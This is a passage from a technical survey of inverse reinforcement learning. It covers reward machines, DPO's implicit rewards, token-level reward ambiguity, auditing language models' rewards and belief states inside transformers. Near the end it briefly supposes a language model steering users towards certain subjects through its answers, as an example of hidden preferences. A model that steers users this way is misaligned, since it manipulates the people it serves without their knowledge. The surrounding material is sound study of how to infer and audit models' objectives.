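where |A| is the number of actions. They set ε to half the observed difference between the two sequences, and require the two error probabilities to add up to less than a chosen threshold. For example, suppose the mail robot goes right 60 percent of the time after one sequence and 40 percent after another. The total difference over both actions is 0.4, so ε is 0.2. With a threshold of 0.05, the observer needs about 220 visits to the hallway after each exact sequence. Since the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length, most long ones will occur far less often.

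Some false differences remain, so the algorithm uses a variant of the solver that satisfies as many pairs as possible while still requiring a valid machine.

In a simpler block-stacking task with no forbidden configuration, 24 solutions remained after 1,000 demonstrations and four after 5,000. After a million, the only two left were versions of the true machine that differed only in naming. The task with the forbidden configuration was harder. Even after a million demonstrations, the remaining machines included one in which the forbidden configuration had no effect if it came after the first target. To rule this machine out, the observer would have to see the agent build the forbidden configuration at that point and later return to the first target. This rarely happens, partly because the agent acts at random after its mistake.

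The method also needs a finite set of states. To test it on a simulated robot arm that touches three targets in order, the researchers divided the arm's angles and speeds into bins, giving about 17.4 million states, and collected a million trajectories. Between 1.4 and 1.9 percent of the differences they identified were false, depending on the threshold, and the ordinary solver found no machine. The more tolerant version found two machines, not counting renamed copies. Removing the false differences by hand gave the same two machines, so the remaining ambiguity came from the limits of the data rather than from the errors.

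The paper's only test on real animals used 200 short recordings of thirsty mice in a dark maze with 127 locations. Limited to two nodes, the algorithm found a single machine, which changes node when the mouse reaches the water. The mice first look for water, then explore or go home.

The two-node memory is plausible, but the evidence for the inferred reward is weaker. About 92 percent of the estimated action probabilities were zero, because the mice visited most locations rarely or never, so the researchers raised every probability to at least 0.05 before inferring the reward. The policy that this reward produces was at a distance of 2.66 from the observed one, compared with 2.97 for a policy that chooses at random, so the reward explains little of what the mice did. A three-node machine did slightly worse, at 2.71.

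A simpler alternative is a fixed window of recent events as the state. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) does this for mice that choose between two water spouts. The state lists the mouse's last few choices and whether each was correct. Each trial has four possibilities, so a window of five trials gives 1,024 states, too many for a fixed set of recordings to cover well. A window also loses any event older than its length, whereas a two-node machine can record a visit to the water indefinitely.

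### Learning the labels as well

So far, the observer has known from the labels which features of the environment matter to the agent's memory. For the patrol robot, the observer knew which squares belonged to which room. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) removes this assumption. The observer now has the agent's action probabilities after each sequence of states, and the solver must assign a label to each state while it builds the machine. The same bound of |S|u² applies, and the proof again removes cycles.

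In the patrol task, sequences of up to nine states were enough to recover both the machine and the four rooms. The solver found 36 solutions, which differ only in how the nodes and labels are named. The starting node and the first state's label are fixed, and the remaining nodes and remaining labels can each be named in six ways.

Using every sequence requires a lot of storage. At length nine, there were already about 414 million pairs of sequences after which the robot behaved differently, and storing them took nearly 25 gigabytes, so the researchers had to give the solver a random sample of these pairs.

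Their second algorithm selects which sequences to examine. It begins with all sequences up to a short length and finds machines that fit them. It then looks for pairs of longer sequences that end in the same state and that about half of these machines put in the same node. The observer queries the agent's action probabilities after each sequence in a pair. If the probabilities differ, every machine that put the two sequences in the same node is wrong, so one query can remove about half of the candidates. If they are the same, the query removes none, because an agent can behave identically in different nodes.

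For the patrol task, the algorithm started with sequences of length six, which left 1,152 candidates. It then made up to 250 queries each time it increased the length. When it used 200 candidates to choose the queries, only the 36 correct solutions remained by length 13 in 29 of 30 trials. Random queries still left an average of 378 candidates.

| | All sequences up to length 9 | Selected sequences up to length 13 |
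|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 382,000 | 10,300 |
| Pairs with different behaviour | 414 million | 0.292 million |
| Storage for these pairs | 24.76 GB | 0.147 GB |
| Average running time | 7,186 seconds | 3,545 seconds |
| Solutions found | 36 | 36 |

The savings in time are smaller than those in storage because solving the initial problem at length six took 2,350 seconds.

In a second task, a warehouse robot carries items from a pickup point to a drop-off point and avoids a danger zone. Sequences of length three left more than 150,000 candidates, and the researchers kept 10,000 of them. Selected queries reduced these to the correct machine in all 15 trials by length 12, while random queries had not done so by length 20.

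For these queries, the observer must be able to put the agent through a chosen sequence of states and then learn its exact action probabilities. An experimenter could do this with a simulated robot but not with a mouse. The algorithm also stops only when all the remaining machines are renamings of one another, which might never happen in a task like block stacking with a forbidden configuration. Shehab and colleagues suggest stopping once all the candidates are policy-equivalent, but they leave a test for policy equivalence to future work.

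### A Bayesian alternative

The satisfiability solver finds a memory before dealing with rewards. Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024) had earlier searched for both at once in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*. They assume that the agent is Boltzmann-rational, so better actions are exponentially more likely. For any complete reward machine, the algorithm computes the optimal values on the product state space and, from them, the probability of the demonstrated actions. It combines this probability with a prior that favours simple machines, in which most labels leave the node unchanged and most rewards are zero.

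There are too many machines to check each one, so the algorithm uses simulated annealing. It starts from a random machine and repeatedly changes some of its arrows and rewards. It always accepts a change that improves the score and sometimes accepts one that lowers it, though less often as the search continues. Accepting some worse changes helps it avoid getting stuck on a machine that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

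The Bayesian method makes better use of limited data in one respect, because every action provides some evidence about every candidate machine, whereas the solver needs many visits to the same state after the same sequence before it can use a difference in behaviour. However, the Bayesian method requires the observer to know the transition probabilities from the start, and a search of practical length may not find the best machine.

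Topper and colleagues tested the method in three small grids, using between 100 and 1,000 demonstrations. They then trained a new agent on each inferred machine and measured how much of the true reward it earned.

| Task | Average reward of the demonstrator | Average reward of the new agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a charging station, avoiding lava and drying off if wet | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Bring coffee to an office without stepping on decorations | 0.55 | 0.68 |
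| The same, with strong coffee worth 2 and weak coffee worth 1 | 1.37 | 2.0 |

The new agents could do better because the demonstrators sometimes made mistakes. But they could perform well even when the inferred machine was wrong, and only the machine for the ordinary coffee task was exactly right. In the charging task, the machine gave the full reward even if the agent was wet when it reached the station. The demonstrator had rarely arrived wet, so the data contained little evidence against this. The mistake did no harm in the test because the best path did not cross water. On a map where the shortest path did, an agent trained on this machine would have no reason to dry off. In the third task, the machine had a wrong arrow for an agent that steps on a decoration while carrying strong coffee, which the best policy never does.

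The method also assumes that the observer knows the number of nodes and the possible reward values, and the second assumption removes much of the usual ambiguity. If the mail robot's rewards must be 0 or 1, for instance, the observer can rule out the equivalent reward for collecting mail without any evidence from behaviour, because it uses other values. An observer who was wrong about the possible values would rule out the true reward in the same way.

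### Two reasons for needing memory

Shehab and colleagues distinguish two main reasons why an agent may need memory. It may have to track its progress in a task, or remember past observations because it cannot see everything that matters now. They aim to recover the first kind of memory. Reward machines can also provide the second kind, as in *Learning Reward Machines* (2021), where the learned machines help agents act well when they see only part of the state. *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2025) uses separate automata for rewards and transitions.

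Behaviour alone may not show which kind of memory an agent has. Suppose the mail robot cannot sense whether it is carrying mail. Its reward is Markov on the full state, which includes whether it has mail, so it needs memory only because it cannot see the mail. A second robot moves between the same rooms, but it sees everything and carries nothing. Its owner wants it to alternate between the mailroom and the office, so it earns 1 for entering the office if it has been to the mailroom since it was last in the office. It needs memory to keep track of whether it has made that trip.

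The two robots have the same best policy, and an observer who sees only rooms would infer the same two-node machine for both. The step that finds the machine uses neither the transition probabilities nor the assumption that the agent acts optimally. It works for any agent that uses fixed rules to update a finite memory from the labels, whatever the memory is for.

The difference matters if the robots' information changes. If the mail robot gets a sensor that shows its load, and it can plan again, it no longer needs the memory. Such a sensor would not help the second robot, which would still need its memory.

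Sometimes the environment provides a clue. In the tiger problem, the first sound is equally likely to come from either side. After one sound from the left, the chance that the next also comes from the left is 74.5 percent, and after two it is 83 percent. Because the sounds depend on earlier ones, an observer who records them can tell that they carry information about something hidden. The mail example provides no such clue, because the hidden mail affects only the reward, which the observer cannot see.

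A machine that counts how many more sounds have come from one side than from the other can reproduce the best policy in the tiger problem. It needs seven nodes, because the agent opens a door once either side leads by three. It also has to count repeated sounds, so the optional condition that a repeated label changes nothing would rule it out. But under a maximum-entropy policy, the agent sometimes keeps listening after one side leads by three, and its action probabilities keep changing as the lead grows. The lead has no upper limit, so no finite machine fits this behaviour exactly, and the theorem about |S|u² labels does not apply.

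## Language models: rewards over whole answers and over tokens

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to each possible next token given all the text so far, and a program draws one at random according to those probabilities. The text is a complete history of what the model has read and written, and researchers differ over how much of it to treat as the state.

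In the answer-level model, the prompt is the state and the whole answer is a single action, after which the episode ends. In the token-level model, each token is an action, and the state is the prompt plus every token written so far. The episode ends when the language model produces an end marker, and there is usually no discounting. Since the state contains the full text, any reward that depends only on the text is Markov in the token-level model.

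### Rewards over whole answers

In RLHF, developers usually start from a reference model π_ref and penalise the new model π for moving away from it. For each prompt x, training aims to maximise

Σ π(y|x) [r(x, y) − λ log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))],

where the sum runs over answers y. This is the maximum-entropy objective with an extra reward of λ log π_ref(y|x). As in Cao and colleagues' derivation, the bracket must have the same value for every answer at the optimum. If V(x) is that value, then

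r(x, y) = λ log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + V(x).

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) turned this formula into a training method, DPO. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and the usual model of noisy comparisons depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so V(x) cancels. DPO can therefore fit the language model directly to the comparisons, without training a separate reward model.

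The paper defines two rewards as equivalent if they differ by a function of the prompt. Equivalent rewards produce the same comparisons and the same optimal model. For example, adding 100 to the reward of every answer to a cooking question would not change how the model answers. The prompt is a fixed context, like the mail robot's building, because the model cannot choose it. In each equivalence class, V(x) is zero for every prompt for only one member, λ log(π/π_ref), which researchers call the implicit reward.

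### Rewards over tokens

A year later, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derived DPO again in the token-level model. If s′ is the text s with token a added, the formula becomes

r(s, a) = λ log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) + V(s) − V(s′),

where V is zero for finished answers. Behaviour does not constrain V for unfinished ones. Two token rewards are therefore equivalent if they differ by Φ(s′) − Φ(s), for any potential Φ that is zero once the answer is complete.

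The two definitions are consistent. Shaping changes the total reward of every complete answer to x by −Φ(x), which depends only on the prompt. Conversely, if the totals of two token rewards differ only by some f(x), then the running total of their difference, minus f(x), is a potential that turns one into the other. The potential of the prompt corresponds to the function of x that the answer-level model leaves undetermined, and the potentials of unfinished answers determine when the reward arrives.

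Adding 1 to the reward of every token is not an equivalent change if answers can differ in length, because it favours longer answers.

### The smallest example

Suppose there is one prompt, the vocabulary has two tokens, A and B, and every answer is two tokens long. The answer-level model has four rewards, one each for AA, AB, BA and BB. Adding the same number to all four doesn't change behaviour, so one dimension is free and behaviour determines the other three.

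The token-level model has six rewards, two for the first token and four for the second, since the second token's reward can depend on the first. The potentials of the empty answer, of A and of B are all free, so behaviour determines only the remaining three dimensions. This is the same number as before, because the language model has only three independent probabilities: the chance that it starts with A, the chance that it continues with A after A, and the chance that it continues with A after B.

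Let λ be 1, and let the reference model choose each token with probability 0.5. A developer gives a reward of log 5 ≈ 1.61 for AA and 0 for the other answers. The trained model writes AA five times as often as each of the others, or 62.5 percent of the time. It starts with A 75 percent of the time. After A, it writes A again about 83 percent of the time, and after B it writes A and B equally often. The table shows three rewards that produce this model.

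| Token | Reward at the end | Reward at the start | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 0 | 1.61 | 0.41 |
| B first | 0 | 0 | −0.69 |
| A after A | 1.61 | 0 | 0.51 |
| B after A | 0 | −1.61 | −1.10 |
| A after B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B after B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first reward is the developer's. The second adds 1.61 when the model starts with A and subtracts it if the next token is B. The third, the implicit reward, is negative for starting with B, although the developer attached no penalty to that token. A model that starts with B can no longer write AA, and the implicit reward includes that loss immediately.

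The implicit reward of a token equals its actual reward plus the resulting change in the value of the text, V(s′) − V(s). Behaviour determines this sum, but not how much of it comes from each term. A large implicit reward may mean that the token itself earned a reward, or that it made a later reward more likely.

Rafailov and colleagues (2024) examined a model trained to summarise Reddit posts. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the job from entry level to management. When they coloured each token by its implicit reward, the tokens for the two errors stood out. This suggests that a model trained only on comparisons of whole summaries can locate errors within a summary. However, the researchers inspected only a few examples, by eye, and the results would look the same whether the true reward arrived at the false salary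 or at the end of the summary.

### Later claims about rewards inside language models

Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, made the link between the two models more precise. They note that any reward for a whole answer can be assigned to its last token. They also prove a one-to-one correspondence between token rewards and logits, the scores a network converts into probabilities. With λ = 1, the reward of a token is its logit minus the value of the resulting text, where the value is log Σ exp(logit) over the possible next tokens.

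This result gives exactly one reward for each set of logits, but the ambiguity remains, because raising all the logits after a given text by the same amount changes the reward and leaves the probabilities unchanged. In the two-token example, raising both logits after A by 1 lowers the reward for starting with A by 1 and raises the reward for each token after it by 1. Rafailov and colleagues had already pointed out in 2024 that this free shift in the logits is the potential.

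The shift matters for claims that ordinary training builds a reward function into a language model. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalist Reward Models* that any model trained to predict the next token contains a reward equivalent to one that IRL would learn from the same text. *LC-ERD* (2026) goes further and identifies the logits with the optimal Q-function behind the text. However, the usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it is the same for every set of shifts. The logits are therefore one of many Q-functions that fit the text equally well, and two networks with identical behaviour can yield different per-token rewards.

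*Beyond Imitation* (2025) proves that training a model to imitate expert text is a special case of inverse soft-Q learning, an inverse reinforcement learning method. The paper defines each token's reward relative to a baseline that the researcher chooses.

*Length Value Model* (2026) uses predictions of an answer's length as a potential on unfinished text, which gives the model feedback at every token without changing the overall task. The task is guaranteed to stay the same only if the potential stays fixed during training.

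Per-token rewards can also be unstable in practice. *Se-DPO* (2026) tracked which tokens had the largest implicit rewards during training. The ranking moved closer to the final one over time, but the top fifth of tokens still overlapped only partly with the final top fifth. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) finds that implicit rewards depend heavily on the exact tokens in an answer. Training can lower the reward of an answer that says the same thing as a preferred one in different words.

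#### When the network cannot represent the right model

The original argument for DPO assumes that the network can represent any set of answer probabilities. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) drop this assumption in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*. A real network has far fewer parameters than there are possible answers, so it may be unable to express any reward in the true reward's class. DPO then finds the closest reward the network can express, where closeness depends on how often each pair of answers appears in the data.

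Their example has three answers with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The model has a single parameter θ, and its probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. The reference model has θ = 0, so it chooses each answer a third of the time. Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third answers. Fitting them requires the implicit reward of the first answer to exceed that of the third by about 1, so λθ ≈ 1. If λ is 2, the probability of the first answer rises to 51 percent, and that of the second answer, the best one, falls to 19 percent. The average true reward drops from 2 to about 1.88, even with unlimited data that follow the assumed model of comparisons.

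Reinforcement learning on the true reward would avoid this mistake. When λ is large, it sets θ to approximately (r₁ − r₂)/(2λ), which is negative here and so favours the second answer. This value does not depend on r₃, so behaviour fixes only the difference r₁ − r₂ and leaves two of the three reward numbers free, whereas a fully flexible model would leave one. The set of equivalent rewards therefore depends on what the network can represent as well as on the state. Gopalan and colleagues use such equivalence classes to design a corrected method, AuxDPO, which matched people's preferences better than DPO in their tests on language models.

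### Inferring a language model's reward from its answers

Several studies have used IRL to recover the reward that developers used in training. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier to supply the true reward. They then looked for a reward that scored the trained models' answers above the toxic answers the models gave to the same prompts before training.

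They define the state as the text so far and the action as a token, but the reward they learn scores whole outputs, so in effect they use the answer-level model. When the original training had worked well, the recovered rewards distinguished toxic from non-toxic sentences with 84 percent accuracy for the smaller model and 89 percent for the larger one. Training the smaller model with the recovered reward reduced its rate of toxic outputs from 12.4 percent to 6.2 percent, compared with 6.7 percent with the original reward. In the larger model, both rewards reduced the rate only from about 24 percent to 22 percent.

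Joselowitz and colleagues saved a reward after each of 60 training passes. Eight of these classified text about equally well but had very different values. Some mainly penalised toxic text, while others mainly rewarded harmless text. They see this variety as useful because a developer can choose the reward that best suits the task. But the model's behaviour gives no reason to think that any one of these rewards was used to train it.

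Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, measure the ambiguity directly. They treat the prompt as the state and the completion as the action, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features of the completion. They keep a probability distribution over the weights and update it with five rounds of data. They tested this method on models with up to 8 billion parameters, using completions of about 20 tokens.

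The distribution narrowed with each round, which made the inferred rewards more useful for training. A model trained on the reward from the first round learned to avoid toxic words by writing repetitive and broken text. Training on rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true reward, without this problem. In a separate test of helpfulness, the trained model's answer scored higher than the baseline's under the inferred reward about 73 percent of the time.

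Bou and colleagues interpret the narrowing as a reduction in non-identifiability, but the reduction is only among rewards that depend on the completion alone. Their method excludes shifts that depend on the prompt before any data are used, so the narrowing is not evidence about those shifts. Assuming that the reward depends only on the completion also makes scores for different prompts comparable, which both studies need when they classify single texts as toxic or not. This assumption is reasonable for toxicity but less so for helpfulness, since the same answer can be helpful after one prompt and useless after another.

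An auditor who can read the trained and reference models' probabilities may not need to search for a reward. If training reached its optimum, λ log(π/π_ref) gives the answer-level reward up to a function of the prompt. Inferring a reward from sampled answers is useful when the auditor lacks those probabilities or wants a simpler reward that applies to new text.

*Learning from Failures* (2025) focuses on pairs of answers that the inferred reward ranks wrongly or with little confidence. In synthetic tasks with a known reward, it evaluates the inferred reward partly with STARC, a distance between rewards that ignores harmless shaping.

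*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) learns a reward for each token given the text before it. Researchers can apply this reward to every token or only to the last one. Feedback at every token may help a model learn faster, but it cannot show which steps an expert values.

### When the observer sees only part of the text

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an observer may see only the answer. In the two-token example, suppose the first token is the reasoning and the second is the answer. The model answers A 75 percent of the time, so an observer who treats the answer as the only action infers that A is worth log 3 ≈ 1.10 more than B. Answering A is actually worth 1.61 more than answering B when the reasoning token is A, and the same as B when the reasoning token is B.

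The inferred reward predicts the original model's answers perfectly, but it can fail for a model that reasons differently. Suppose a new reference model always writes B as its reasoning. After training on the true reward, it would still choose evenly between the two answers, but after training on the inferred reward, it would answer A 75 percent of the time. The results differ because the observer attributed to the answer alone a reward that was for a combination of reasoning and answer.

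This is less of a problem if the goal concerns only answers. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) uses a set of questions and expert answers, with no reasoning included, to train a model to reason. A second model learns to tell the expert's answers from the trained model's. The reward depends only on the answer, so the trained model can use any reasoning that leads to answers like the expert's. We cannot tell from the expert's answers alone whether the expert also cared how people reached them.

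An observer may also be unable to see earlier context. Suppose half of a model's conversations begin with a hidden instruction to be brief. The model gives a short answer 90 percent of the time with the instruction and 10 percent without it. An observer who sees only the questions and answers finds that half the answers are short and may conclude that the model is indifferent to length. As with the mail robot's turns, the observer could detect the mistake from the order of events, because short answers cluster in the same conversations.

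Splitting a conversation into separate prompts and answers can also hide a language model's preferences about later prompts. The language model cannot choose its first prompt, but its answers influence what the user writes next. If it steers users towards certain subjects, modelling the whole conversation lets us explain this as a preference about later prompts. Modelling each answer separately means treating each new prompt as given, so we would have to explain the steering as a preference for certain answers.

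### The state inside the network

An observer could also look for the state the network itself uses, rather than choosing one from the text. A transformer, the usual kind of network in language models, keeps a list of numbers for each position in the text. Each layer adds to this list, which is called the residual stream. Shai and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, tested whether these numbers contain beliefs about hidden states.

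Researchers trained small transformers to predict sequences from processes with hidden states. One process, called Mess3, has three hidden states, so an observer's belief about the current state is a point in a triangle. An ideal observer's beliefs form a fractal in that triangle. The researchers found a linear map from the final residual stream to the triangle that closely reproduced the fractal. The network had learned to represent these beliefs, although its training rewarded only next-token prediction.

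In *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), Piotrowski and colleagues found a different fractal in an intermediate layer of the same kind of network, before the belief pattern appeared at the end. An observer therefore has to know where in the network to look for a belief. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) studied two processes that influence each other. The network represented beliefs about each process separately, and a linear map recovered them, explaining at least 99.2 percent of their variance.

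The evidence from realistic text is weaker. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) added a hidden variable with eight possible values to natural-looking text and trained a network on the text. The best layer explained 49 percent of the variance in an ideal observer's beliefs. The beliefs read from the network identified the current value 58 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for the ideal observer.

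*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched for similar patterns in a language model without knowing the hidden variables in advance. A group of features may form a triangle simply because the features cover different kinds of context, so these patterns can be misleading. Only one candidate group both helped predict the text and changed the model's output as expected when the researchers altered it. The researchers call their findings preliminary.

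These studies are about prediction, and a state that is sufficient for predicting text may not be sufficient for defining a reward. Suppose each token is A or B, decided by an independent toss of a fair coin. Earlier tokens do not help to predict later ones, so the belief never changes. An objective might still give a reward of 1 to each ten-token sequence with an even number of As. No reward that depends only on the belief and the next token could express this objective, because the belief does not record whether the count so far is even or odd. A network may also represent facts that help it predict text but are irrelevant to its goal.

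With fixed weights, the text so far determines the network's internal state, so any reward that depends on the internal state is also a function of that text. Defining rewards on the internal state therefore adds no new rewards to the token-level model. It can only exclude some, because texts that produce the same internal state must then have the same rewards.

That restriction could still be useful. If the internal state also determined the model's choices, the next internal state and whether the answer was finished, the earlier argument about irrelevant memory would apply, and there would be one free number per internal state instead of one per unfinished text. But finding a belief in the network would not justify the restriction, because the reward might depend on differences between texts that the belief does not capture.
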